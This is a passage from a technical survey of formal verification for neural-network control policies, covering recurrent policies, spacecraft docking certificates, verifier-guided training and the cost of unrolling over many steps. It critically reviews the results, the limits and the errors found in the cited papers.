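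The other search starts with every possible state and memory value and follows them forward. For the earlier neuron that computes max(0, 0.5m + x), with inputs between −3 and 3, a search from the initial state never stops adding values because the largest possible value keeps rising towards 6. If the memory could instead start anywhere up to 100, its upper limit would fall to 53, 29.5, 17.75, 11.9, 8.9, 7.5 and 6.7. After seven steps the value is below 7 wherever it started in that range, and a bounded search can cover the steps before that. RnnVerify's linear invariants could not prove this bound for long runs.

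On the cart and pole, the method proved that a policy with two layers of 16 neurons keeps the pole within each of four angle limits forever, taking at most 12 seconds per query. For a policy with a single layer of 16, it found violations within three seconds. For a single layer of 32, two of the four queries timed out after 10,000 seconds. These timeouts should not leave any angle limit unproven, because the paper reports an invariant for the strictest one, and a pole that stays within that limit also stays within the others.

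As printed, the formula limits the pole's angle on only one side, so a pole that fell the other way could satisfy it. This may be a mistake, since the lander's formula limits the tilt on both sides. The researchers also replaced the simulator's trigonometric functions with piecewise-linear approximations, and they report no margin for the approximation error. The proof therefore applies to the approximate cart, and small errors could add up over an unlimited run.

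To refute "eventually", the method looks for a loop without good states, as whiRL does, except that the memory has to repeat too. The printed algorithm is flawed because it reports a loop if some state is reachable both at step t and at an earlier step, even in different runs. For example, a countdown might start at 1 or 2 and end at the good state 0. State 1 is both an initial state and the successor of 2, so the algorithm reports a loop, although both runs reach 0. whiRL's formula avoids this because all of its states belong to one run.

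The researchers used this search to check whether a pendulum eventually swings upright. The pendulum's starting position varies, so if their code follows the printed algorithm, any violations it reported could be false alarms. Replaying the violations would show whether they are real. The researchers searched up to 20 steps, and three of the four queries timed out for a policy with two layers of ten neurons.

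The paper tests nested formulas on groups of two and four agents that have to spread out over a set of landmarks. The two properties are that the first agent eventually stays at landmarks and that it keeps returning to them, with time limits of up to nine steps. The paper reports that the formula for staying holds and the one for returning fails, which is impossible because an agent that stays at landmarks also keeps visiting them. The text introduces the properties in the opposite order from the formulas, so the names were probably swapped.

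### Estimating how often memory leads to a bad action

Marzari and Marchesini (2026) present RNN-ProVe in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The method fixes one situation, such as a robot standing next to an obstacle, and estimates the share of memory values possible in that situation for which the policy chooses a bad action. It does not need the environment described as constraints, but it also does not check whole runs.

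The difficulty is to tell which memory values can really occur. RNN-ProVe learns this from training:

1. While the policy trains, the method records each state together with the policy's memory at that moment.
2. It trains a classifier on these records to judge whether a given memory value can occur in a given state.
3. It draws random memory values and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
4. It runs the policy on the accepted values and calculates the share of bad actions.

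A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of samples needed. For the estimated share to be within ε of the true one with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

For an error of two percentage points and δ = 0.0005, this is about 10,400 accepted values. Halving the error requires four times as many. The final margin also includes the classifier's measured error rate and the uncertainty in that measurement.

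The table shows the results for robots in grids with obstacles, at 99% confidence. The baseline uses bounds on the network instead of samples.

| Grid | Bad actions | Margin (percentage points) | Baseline | Sampling without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.42% | ±1.0 | 1.44%, in 223 s | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.37% | ±1.05 | 13.01%, in 1,051 s | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.79% | ±2.61 | no answer in 45 minutes | 4.94% |

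RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds for each estimate. The last column shows that without the classifier, the policy looks much worse than it is, because most random memory values never occur in practice. The method also worked for two robots that push a box together, where it reports the result for the worse robot.

This guarantee is much weaker than a proof. In the largest grid, the margin is wider than the estimate, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to more than 3%. Even if no sample led to a bad action, some untested memory value still could. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations would require very many samples. They also limit the method to discrete states, observations and actions.

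The stated margin depends on the classifier being as accurate on random memory values as on its test data. Its training and test data both come from the policy's training, so neither includes histories that never occurred there. Small classifier errors can also have a large effect. In the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64% of its test data and accepted only about 12.7% of the random values. If it wrongly accepted 1.64% of all random values, about 13% of the accepted values would be errors, five times the stated margin.

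The percentages are not collision rates either, because memory values that the robot almost never has count as much as common ones. They are more useful for comparing situations. In the 8 × 8 grid, the bad actions were concentrated in particular cells near obstacles, even though the policies had performed well in training. An engineer could use a map of these cells to decide which situations to examine with a slower, exact method.

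## Spacecraft docking: training a policy so that it can be proven

In most of the cases so far, researchers trained a policy first and looked for a proof afterwards. If the proof fails, they can discard the policy, put a shield around it, or retrain it with the proof in mind. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) took the third option for a small spacecraft that has to dock with another. They simplified the policy and its training until k-induction succeeded, but the property they proved is only part of what docking requires. In a companion paper, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, largely the same group (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) trained a second network alongside the policy to serve as the proof. This proof covered both docking and the speed limit,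 though over a smaller area.

### The docking task

The target spacecraft, the chief, always sits at the origin of a flat coordinate system. The policy steers the other one, the deputy. Its state consists of four numbers: the position (x, y) in metres and the velocities ẋ and ẏ. At each step the policy sets two thrusts, Fx and Fy, between −1 and 1 newton. The equations of motion are

- ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fx/m
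- ÿ = −2nẋ + Fy/m

where m is the deputy's mass, 12 kilograms, and n is the rate at which the chief orbits, 0.001027 radians per second. The terms with n come from the orbit and are weak at close range. Full thrust accelerates the deputy by 0.083 metres per second squared, while 3n²x is only about 0.00008 at a distance of 25 metres.

These equations are a standard linear approximation of how two nearby spacecraft move relative to each other. For a fixed time step, their solution gives the next state as a linear function of the current state and the thrust, so Marabou can represent the transition without approximating it further. (The solution printed in both papers contains slips. Taken literally, a thrust of 1 newton in the x direction would change ẋ by more than 160 metres per second in one step. The simulated deputies dock, so the code presumably uses the correct version.)

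The original benchmark counts the deputy as docked when it is within 0.5 metres of the chief. This region is a circle, which linear constraints can't describe exactly, so the proofs use a square with sides of 0.7 metres. The square's corners are 0.495 metres from its centre, so any deputy inside it also counts as docked in the original benchmark.

The speed limit depends on the distance:

√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²)

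This allows 0.2 metres per second at the chief and about 0.25 at 25 metres. Both square roots are lengths of arrows, and such a length can be bounded above and below by piecewise-linear functions. The lower bound is the arrow's longest projection onto a fixed set of directions, since no projection is longer than the arrow. Dividing this projection by the cosine of half the angle between neighbouring directions gives the upper bound. With eight directions, the arrow (3, 4), whose length is 5, gets the bounds 4.95 and 5.36. Mandal and colleagues used 400 directions, which brings the bounds within 0.003% of each other.

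A state counts as unsafe if the upper bound on its speed exceeds the limit computed from the lower bound on its distance. The approximation is sound because every truly unsafe state meets this condition. A few safe states also meet it, but only those with speeds within about a hundredth of a millimetre per second of the limit.

### Making the policy easier to verify

Mandal and colleagues first tried k-induction on a policy with the benchmark's original design, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The queries were slow, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the deputy starts about 0.7 metres from the chief, almost at rest, and moves steadily away for many steps before it turns back.

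They then made four changes, which they call design for verification:

- **Starting positions:** training starts within 5 metres of the chief instead of 150, and the deputy has to come within 0.25 metres instead of 0.5.
- **Observations:** the policy no longer receives its overall speed or the current speed limit, both of which are non-linear functions of the state.
- **Reward:** the part of the reward for approaching the chief uses the Manhattan distance, |x| + |y|, in place of the straight-line distance.
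- **Network:** each hidden layer has 20 neurons instead of 256, and ReLUs replace the hyperbolic tangents.

The new distance reward also gives more points for progress near the chief. Shortening the distance from 5 to 4.5 metres earns about 0.07 points, while covering the last half metre earns about 1.13. The retrained policy flew almost straight to the chief from the starting point of the counterexample above. Because the comparison made all four changes at once, it does not show which mattered most.

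The property requires that after k steps, either the Manhattan distance |x| + |y| or the speed |ẋ| + |ẏ| is lower than at the start by more than some ε. Requiring the distance alone to fall would be too strict, because even a good policy sometimes moves the deputy away for a while, for instance when it starts with an outward velocity. If the property holds in every state, the deputy cannot drift away forever. If its distance never fell, its speed would have to fall by more than ε every k steps, and from a speed of 0.4 with ε = 0.01 that can happen at most 40 times.

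The proof covers positions up to 25 metres from the chief along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. Mandal and colleagues divided this region into 25 parts, split any part that timed out, and ended with 71. The property held in all of them, with k ranging from 1 to 12 and a median of 3. Parts near the chief were the hardest to verify. The median running time per part was 1.76 seconds, the average 194 seconds and the longest 72 minutes. The total was just under four hours, presumably without the attempts that timed out.

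### Why this does not yet prove docking

Suppose the deputy alternates forever between a distance of 3 metres at a speed of 0.1 and a distance of 2.9 metres at a speed of 0.2. Its distance falls on the way in and its speed falls on the way out, so the property holds at every step, but the deputy never gets closer than 2.9 metres. A comet on a closed orbit behaves similarly, speeding up as it approaches the sun and slowing down as it recedes.

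Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that docking needs a second property, which they did not prove. Under this property, whenever the deputy's next step brings it closer, it gets closer by at least ε within some number of steps. But the alternating deputy also satisfies this formula as written, because the formula doesn't restrict the steps that lead away.

A deputy that starts at the edge of the region and moves outward leaves the area where the property is proven, and the proof does not guarantee that it will return. The verified parts must also exclude at least the centre of the docking square, since a deputy at rest there cannot reduce either quantity.

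### Reachability methods that failed

Mandal and colleagues also report several failed attempts. One used polar coordinates, which describe the deputy by its distance and direction from the chief. This simplifies the property because the straight-line distance becomes a single variable. They trained a policy for these coordinates, but the change moved the non-linearity from the property into the transition relation. The equations of motion became highly non-linear, and a tool for enclosing them in piecewise-linear bounds produced results too complex to use.

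Another approach tracks whole sets of states. One version starts from the initial states, computes a set that encloses everything the deputy can reach in k steps, and repeats this from each new set until one fits inside the docking square. No sequence of sets ending inside the square was found. The reverse version starts from the square and looks for states that are certain to enter it, but it was hard to find large enough sets at each step.

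The third approach divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another if any state in the first could lead to a state in the second. If the arrows form no loops and never leave the grid, every run ends at the goal. On the docking problem, the arrows formed loops of increasing length and every cell had a path out of the grid, and making the cells smaller did not help.

The arrows don't record where in a cell the deputy is. If one state in cell A leads to B, and a different state in B leads to C, the grid contains the path A, B, C even if no deputy can fly it. In one such path, the deputy approaches for three steps, then its y velocity changes sign and it drifts out of the grid. This problem was worst at velocities near zero, where a small difference decides which way the deputy goes next.

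### A second network as the proof

The certificate method replaces distance and speed with one number that has to fall at every step. Mandal and colleagues obtain it from a second network, V, which assigns a number to each state. Let x be a whole state and x′ the state that follows it under the policy. V is a certificate if there are constants α > β and ε > 0 such that

1. V(x) ≤ β for every initial state,
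2. V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β,
3. V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state.

A run starts in a state where V is at most β. Each step lowers V until the run reaches the goal, so V never rises to α, where the unsafe states begin. V also has a lowest value, so it can't keep falling forever and the run must reach the goal. V is called a neural Lyapunov barrier certificate because it serves as both a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system reaches its goal, and a barrier function, which they use to prove that it avoids unsafe states.

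The method can succeed where k-induction fails for every k. In the earlier example, the policy was 2·ReLU(x − 2), its output became the next state, runs started between 0 and 1, and states of 5 or more were bad. Suppose the goal is to reach 0.1 or less. Then V(x) = x is a certificate with β = 2, α = 5 and ε = 0.1:

- Every initial state has a value of at most 1.
- From any state above 0.1 and up to 2, the next state is 0, so the value falls by more than 0.1.
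- Every bad state has a value of at least 5.

The states that caused the false alarms in k-induction have values above β, so the second condition does not apply to them.

Only the second condition involves time, and it compares a state with its immediate successor, so the query needs one copy of the policy and two of V. In the docking study, the policy has 40 ReLUs and V has 60, so the query has 160. Unrolling the policy for 50 steps would take 2,000 ReLUs, and in simulations of policies of various sizes, those that docked reliably took at least 50 steps on average.

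In the same simulations, the speed limit was harder to learn than docking. All but the smallest network docked in at least 99% of 4,000 trials. But a network with two layers of 32 neurons stayed within the speed limit in only 5% of trials, compared with 100% for two layers of 64 and 92% for two layers of 200.

### Training, checking and adding counterexamples

V has to be right everywhere, and random training points will miss some violations. Mandal and colleagues therefore alternate between training and verification:

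1. They train an initial policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. They train the policy and V together on sampled states. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, adds a penalty whenever an initial state's value is too high or a step fails to lower the value by enough. Training continues until the loss is zero.
3. Marabou searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If there is none, the proof is complete.
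4. Otherwise, they add the counterexample and some points near it to the training data, and return to step 2 with a lower learning rate. The neighbouring points discourage the networks from correcting only the single state.

They also simplified what V has to learn. A few lines of code around the network return −10 for goal states and 1.2 for unsafe states without running the network. With α just above 1, the third condition holds automatically. The verifier still has to check that no step from a state with V(x) ≤ β leads into the unsafe region.

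Far more attempts succeeded with this filtering than without it. The deputy starts at rest in a square around the chief, and a state is unsafe if the deputy exceeds the speed limit or is more than a metre outside that square. Each method had five attempts at each square size, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt. Without the filter, one attempt succeeded when the square extended 1 metre from the chief along each axis, and none succeeded on larger squares. With it, all five succeeded at both 1 and 2 metres, two at 3 metres, and none at 4 or 5.

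To cover larger starting regions, Mandal and colleagues chained several policies, each with its own certificate. The first policy brings the deputy from the 3-metre square to the chief. The second starts from the 5-metre square and only has to reach states where the first certificate's value is at most β, where the first policy takes over. A simple program selects which policy to run. The table shows some of the results. The time covers all stages, while the last two columns describe only the final stage.

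| Starting square | Policies in the chain | Shortest total time | Training rounds | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 m | 1 | 1.2 hours | 3–10 | 5 of 5 |
| ±3 m | 1 | 1.0 hours | 2–3 | 2 of 5 |
| ±5 m | 2 | 1.8 hours | 2–9 | 5 of 5 |
| ±7 m | 3 | 2.5 hours | 2–3 | 5 of 5 |
| ±9 m | 4 | 3.6 hours | 2–5 | 5 of 5 |
| ±11 m | 5 | 5.7 hours | 1–5 | 5 of 5 |

The times are optimistic, because they count only the fastest attempt at each stage. For the 11-metre square, the five final attempts took 7.7 hours on average. The chain also starts from the 3-metre policy, for which three of five attempts had failed. The result is still much stronger than the one from k-induction, because it proves that the deputy docks and never exceeds the speed limit on the way. However, it covers a smaller region, 11 metres instead of 25, and only runs that start from rest. In the original benchmark, the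 deputy starts up to 150 metres away.

The proof gives only a loose bound on how long docking takes. With ε = 10⁻⁷, V may need 10 million steps to fall by 1, which is almost four months if a step lasts a second. Real runs are probably far shorter, but the certificate does not prove that. Such a small margin also leaves little room for rounding errors, which are about as large as ε when a computer stores numbers near 1 in single precision.

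It is also unclear whether the certified policies dock more slowly or use more fuel than the original ones. The loss in step 2 does not reward speed or fuel savings, and Mandal and colleagues do not compare the policies on either.

The number of rounds gives some evidence on whether removing one counterexample leads to others. Before each check, the loss was zero on all the training data, including the earlier counterexamples, so any violation the verifier then found was one it had not found before. Some attempts went through several such rounds before they succeeded. Retraining may have created these violations, or they may already have existed, since the verifier does not list every violation at once. Corsi and colleagues found that a policy's weak spots move during training, which suggests that retraining created at least some of the violations. The process usually ended in this study,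 but it is not guaranteed to.

### Adjusting the reward by how far a property fails

Reintrainer, the training framework for which Yang and colleagues wrote the DRLP language, measures how far a policy is from satisfying a property. A counterexample does not show this, because it is a single point. Reintrainer changes a number in the property and calls the verifier repeatedly to find the strictest version that the network satisfies. Suppose the output should be above 0 for all positive inputs. If the verifier can prove only that it is above −5, the gap is 5. If more training raises the provable bound to −2, the gap shrinks to 2.

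Reintrainer then penalizes forbidden actions by lowering their reward, with a larger penalty the deeper the state lies inside the region where the property applies. If an action is forbidden for inputs between 0 and 10, and the network is equally sensitive at both ends of that range, the penalty at 1 is a fifth of the penalty at 5. For properties that span several steps, part of the penalty also applies to the steps that led to the violation. Training ends only when the verifier has proved every property.

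Yang and colleagues tested this on six standard control tasks. The table compares its average reward with that of ordinary training (higher is better).

| Task | Ordinary training | Property after ordinary training | Reintrainer (property proven in all cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | −103.8 | violated | −101.9 |
| Pole on a cart | 500 | violated | 500 |
| Pendulum | −142.9 | holds | −132.9 |
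| B1, a small non-linear system | −122.0 | holds | −119.1 |
| B2, another such system | −20.9 | holds | −20.8 |
| Tora, a cart on a spring | −50 | violated | −50 |

Reintrainer repaired all three violated properties without losing reward. An earlier framework that also verifies during training left the same three violated, and its pendulum policy scored only −328.9. Reintrainer's rewards tied with those of ordinary training in two of the six cases, although Yang and colleagues describe them as significantly better in every case. For the car, the pendulum and B2, the difference is much smaller than the variation between episodes.

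They state that adding the penalties to the reward does not change the optimal policy. If so, the penalties can help training find a policy that is both good and safe, but they cannot help when the policy with the highest reward violates the property. The six tasks may not contain such a conflict between reward and safety.

### The verifier as a teacher

Avraham Raviv, Hillel Kugler and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University use counterexamples differently, as demonstrations for the agent to learn from. *Learning Through Imitation by Using Formal Verification* applies this method to agents whose actions have deterministic outcomes, and *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods* (2023) extends it to random outcomes. They tested the extended method on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. Periodically during training,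 a model checker tests whether the agent's current best actions lead to the goal from every starting point. If they do not, it returns a run as a counterexample, and the agent trains on that run as if it came from an expert.

The paper describes this run as one that violates the requirement. Such a run would teach the agent only what to avoid. A model checker can also supply good examples. If we ask it to prove that the goal is unreachable, any counterexample it finds is a route to the goal.

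On 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids, ordinary training almost never produced an agent that reached the goal. Training with the model checker made success considerably more likely. The agents stored their values in a table instead of a neural network, so the model checker had only a finite number of states to search.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to neural networks. They report higher success rates, safer policies and up to 70% fewer training episodes on Frozen Lake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Fewer episodes may not mean less total computation, because the verifier also takes time to run.

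### Congestion controllers that train with a verifier

Ordinary training can make a policy worse at satisfying a property. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) reports this for Orca, another learned congestion controller. As Orca's reward rose during training, its score on the desired property fell.

Orca adjusts the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit. A conventional algorithm computes a window, and Orca's network multiplies it by a factor between ¼ and 4. C3 trains the same network with an extra reward from a verifier. C3's performance property requires that the window not grow if recent queueing delays were all in the top quarter of their range, and not shrink if they were all in the bottom quarter. A robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by at most 1%.

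At each training step, the verifier computes an interval that contains every window change the network could make for the delays in question. The extra reward is the share of this interval that satisfies the property. If the window must not shrink and the interval runs from −2 to 6, the extra reward is 6/8 = 0.75. The extra reward makes up a quarter of the total, and the ordinary reward makes up the rest.

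The verifier could then prove the performance property at 50–71% of the time steps, depending on the network conditions and the part of the property. This was 1.8 to 6.5 times as often as for Orca. It could prove the robustness property at 44–70% of the time steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca. Each proof varies only the delay and keeps the other inputs at the values observed at that moment, so it does not cover all inputs. A missing proof does not mean that the property is violated.

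C3's 95th-percentile queueing delay was also 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones. With random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay, Orca lost up to 18% of its link utilization, while the controller trained for robustness lost at most 2%.

C3's main loss was on links with large buffers and highly variable capacity, where it used 7.5% less of the available bandwidth than Orca. Raising the weight of the verifier's reward from a quarter to a half cut delays by another 32% but also cut utilization by 8.2%. Training was also slower, at 6.2 epochs per second instead of 29.6.

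The verifier scores whole ranges of delays, so C3 does not have to find and repair counterexamples one at a time. But it checks only single decisions, so a controller that kept its window constant forever on an idle link would satisfy the performance property. Checking properties that span several steps would require a model of the network environment, which C3 does not have. The later version of the paper, *Canopy*, keeps the graded feedback and calls it quantitative certification. In the C3 experiments, separate controllers learned the performance and robustness properties, so it remains open whether training for one would undo the other.

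## How the number of steps limits what can be proven

With certificates, the docking study avoided unrolling, which would have required joining at least 50 copies of the policy. Most of the unrolled queries in the earlier case studies covered 12 steps or fewer. Each extra copy makes a query harder, but the practical limit also depends on the property, the training and, above all, how freely the environment can behave.

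### More copies, more cases

Eliyahu and colleagues point out that using k copies of a network with n ReLUs raises the worst case from 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons to 2ᵏⁿ. Aurora has 48 neurons, so one copy has up to 2⁴⁸ combinations (about 280 trillion), and eight copies have up to 2³⁸⁴, a number with 116 digits.

A solver can skip most of these combinations if it finds tight ranges for the ReLUs' inputs, because a ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no case split. The ranges are often tight in the first copy, because the query limits the network's inputs directly. The ranges in later copies depend on those in earlier ones and usually get looser with each copy.

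### How bounds loosen from copy to copy

Take a loop of two neurons, a and b. Both start between 0 and 0.5, and at every step both take the same new value:

max(0, 1 + a − b)

After the first step a and b are equal, so a − b is 0 and both neurons stay at exactly 1 from the second step on. Interval arithmetic, which stores a separate range for each neuron, gives a very different picture:

| Step | True value of each neuron | Computed range of 1 + a − b | Computed range after the ReLU | State of both ReLUs |
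|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | active |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | active |
| 3 | 1 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 3 | undecided |
| 4 | 1 | −2 to 4 | 0 to 4 | undecided |
| 5 | 1 | −3 to 5 | 0 to 5 | undecided |

The separate ranges don't record that a equals b. At step 2 they allow a = 1.5 together with b = 0.5, which never happens. By step 5, six of the ten ReLUs are undecided. This leaves 64 combinations, only one of which is possible. Every further step multiplies the number of combinations by four.

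The error also compounds in verifiers that, like Lin and Hong's, enclose an undecided ReLU between straight lines. If the ReLU's input lies between l and u, the upper line exceeds the ReLU's output by −lu/(u − l) at an input of 0. This gap is 0.75 for the range from −1 to 3 and 1.875 for the range from −3 to 5. A range that is too wide therefore gives a looser line, which widens the ranges in the next copy.

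Verifiers can slow this down by carrying formulas forward instead of numbers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN bounds an output by a linear formula in the original inputs and inserts numbers only at the end. In the example, a and b have the same formula after the first step, so they cancel and the verifier finds the exact value of 1. One such calculation takes about as much computation as a gradient during training. In larger networks, some ReLUs stay undecided and the lines that bound them are inexact, so the error still builds up, though usually more slowly than with intervals.

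### Measured running times

The table gives the running times for Aurora, Pensieve and the TurtleBot, with the total number of neurons in each unrolled network.

| Query | Steps | Neurons in all copies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, eventual change | up to 10 | up to 480 | seconds |
| Aurora, eventual decrease | 1–3 | 48–144 | seconds |
| | 4–6 | 192–288 | minutes |
| | 7–8 | 336–384 | hours |
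| | 9–10 | 432–480 | more than 24 hours |
| TurtleBot, collisions | 1 | 32 | usually seconds |
| TurtleBot, alternating turns | 2 | 64 | usually minutes |
| TurtleBot, full turns | 12 | 384 | usually a few hours; about 29% exceeded 12 hours |
| Pensieve | 2 | 768 | a few seconds |
| | 8 | 3,072 | about an hour |

The growth is clearest in the results for Aurora's eventual decrease. If "seconds" at k = 3 means ten seconds and "hours" at k = 7 means two hours, each extra step multiplied the time by about five. This is far below the worst case, in which each step multiplies the number of combinations by 280 trillion. But if the time kept growing fivefold per step, even a computer 100 times as fast would add fewer than three steps in the same time.

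### Why size alone does not decide

Eight copies of Aurora and 12 copies of the TurtleBot policy have the same number of neurons, and both took hours. Pensieve had eight times as many neurons and took about an hour, with many of its inputs fixed. The computing conditions also differed. Eliyahu and colleagues used a single thread of a 2.5 GHz processor and allowed 24 hours per query, while Amir and colleagues allowed the TurtleBot queries 12 hours and 2 gigabytes of memory. A query that needed 15 hours would therefore count as solved in the first study and as a timeout in the second.

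The two Aurora properties make a cleaner comparison because the network and the machine were the same. Eventual change took seconds at k = 10, while eventual decrease ran for more than a day at k = 9. Eventual change fixes every sending ratio, so the only free numbers in its query are latency statistics with ranges at most 0.02 wide. It also forbids only an output of exactly 0, so the solver is done once it rules out that output at one of the steps. Eventual decrease lets the sending ratios vary widely and forbids every output of 0 or more. Wide input ranges leave more ReLUs undecided, and a large set of unwanted outputs is harder to exclude.

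Requiring a loop also helps, because the observations then have to repeat. For k = 5, the loop query for eventual decrease has at most 15 free numbers, while the k-induction query has 42. The loop query took minutes on one thread and the k-induction query took about 4.5 hours on six cores, though the two may have been run on different networks.

The training algorithm affects how many queries go unanswered, even when the architecture and the query stay the same. For the TurtleBot, 52% of 12-step queries had no answer when the policy was trained with DDQN, compared with 22% for Reinforce and 13% for PPO. Amir and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that DDQN's outputs estimate long-term rewards, which may differ little between a left and a right turn. Loose bounds would then often fail to show which action has the highest output.

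### Ways to keep queries short

The methods from the earlier case studies reduce the work in different ways:

| Method | Copies of the policy in one query | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window constraints | k | reduce the free inputs but not the ReLUs |
| k-induction | k, but a small k may be enough | can fail for every k |
| Invariant | 1 | somebody has to find it |
| Certificate | 1, with two copies of a second network | the second network needs training |
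| Reachability, one step at a time | 1, in k successive calculations | errors accumulate |

k-induction, invariants and certificates pay off when a short argument exists, as in RnnVerify's 180-step query, but nobody knows in advance whether one does. Step-by-step reachability always produces an answer of some kind, but the answer may be too loose to prove anything.

### Reachability one step at a time

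This method encloses all initial states in a box, computes bounds on the states that can follow, and uses those bounds as the box for the next step. With exact calculations, the worst case is k × 2ⁿ combinations instead of 2ᵏⁿ. For 12 steps of the TurtleBot network, that is about 52 billion instead of a 116-digit number.

However, each new box discards the relations between variables. In the two-neuron loop, the box after the first step contains a = 1.5 with b = 0.5, so the next range is 0 to 2 even if the verifier analyses that step perfectly. A better single-step verifier would not change the table above, because the error comes from the boxes.

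The method also cannot replace unrolling in the queries about Aurora and the TurtleBot. For Aurora, every state is initial, so the first box already contains the whole state space and the later boxes exclude almost nothing. The TurtleBot's full-turn query depends on the same obstacles staying in place for 12 turns. Checking each step separately only shows that some arrangement of obstacles makes the robot turn right, which is expected. Step-by-step reachability works best for systems that start in a small region and follow known equations.

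Training can make such systems much easier to analyse. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) compute the boxes during training and penalize their volume. They tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to drive around obstacles to a goal. The sampled runs of a simple linear policy avoided the obstacles, but its boxes overlapped one, so they did not prove the policy safe. A network with 64 hidden neurons reached the goal in 24 steps, and none of its boxes touched an obstacle. In another test, two policies behaved almost identically, but the one trained with a heavier volume penalty had much tighter boxes.

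One experiment also gave a result for unlimited time. The box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22, so once the vehicle is in the box for step 22, it can never leave. This argument needs the step-by-step calculation because it requires bounds on what follows from every state in the box, not only the states reachable from the initial ones. However, the proven box is about 5.5 units long and the goal region is 1 unit wide, so the result doesn't show that the vehicle stays at the goal.

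### Whole runs on a GPU

Newer tools combine the two approaches and use graphics processors (GPUs) to do many similar calculations at once. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can split the permitted inputs into smaller boxes and bound tens of thousands of them at the same time. Smaller boxes give tighter lines and leave fewer ReLUs undecided.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this to entire runs. Its tool, CLIPPER, joins the copies of the controller with enclosures of the possibly non-linear equations of motion. It starts with the step-by-step method. Where the resulting sets are too loose to prove the property, it carries linear formulas through the whole run, which preserves the relations between steps.

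The second method still uses the first one's ranges to draw the lines around each ReLU. In the two-neuron loop, the step-by-step range at step 3 is −1 to 3. The ReLU's input is exactly 1 according to the formulas, but the upper line for that range allows an output of 1.5, which is still much closer than 3 to the true value of 1. Recomputing the range from the formulas first would remove the error but require more calculation.

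CLIPPER can also split the states in the middle of a run, not just the initial ones. In two tests with the same number of pieces, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states.

CLIPPER is much faster than two earlier tools that encode runs as mixed-integer programs. On a 50-step cruise-control problem it took 0.5 seconds, while the older tools took 12 and 111 seconds. On a 50-step vehicle problem it took 79 seconds, while they took 66 minutes and 4.5 hours. Of the eight benchmark problems whose specifications hold, it proved six, with horizons of 20 to 50 steps. It failed on the other two, a quadrotor and spacecraft docking, as did every other tool in the comparison. Because CLIPPER works step by step by default, these times do not measure how fast a fully unrolled query would be.

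Fifty steps in these benchmarks and eight in Aurora are hard to compare because the problems are very different. In the benchmarks, the initial state consists of 2 to 12 numbers and determines almost the entire run, so a tool can make progress by splitting the ranges of those numbers, however long the run is. Aurora's five-state run has 42 free ranges, and cutting each in half would give over four trillion boxes. A good tool would not need to split every range, but a GPU does not make this problem easy, as α,β-CROWN's timeouts on single Aurora decisions showed. Akinwande and colleagues did not test CLIPPER on Aurora, Pensieve or the TurtleBot, so we don't know how many steps a GPU would add there.

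### Solved and unsolved problems in 2026

The benchmarks come from an annual competition for neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. All four compute reachable sets. The table shows results for three of them, with the number of control steps worked out from each benchmark's duration and control period.

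| Benchmark | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Vehicle reaching a goal | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33 s | 58 min | unsolved |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 30 | 7 min | 2 min | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | unsolved | no result | unsolved |
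| Pole on a cart | 500 | smaller starting region only | unsolved | no result |

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the one trained on sets of states instead of single points was 6 to 180 times faster to verify. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting region into 640 pieces for the controller trained on points and 25 for the one trained on sets. The training algorithm also made a large difference for the TurtleBot.

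The pole on a cart has by far the longest horizon, at 500 steps, because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the tools' bounds too loose. CORA succeeded only after each of the four starting ranges was shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original region.

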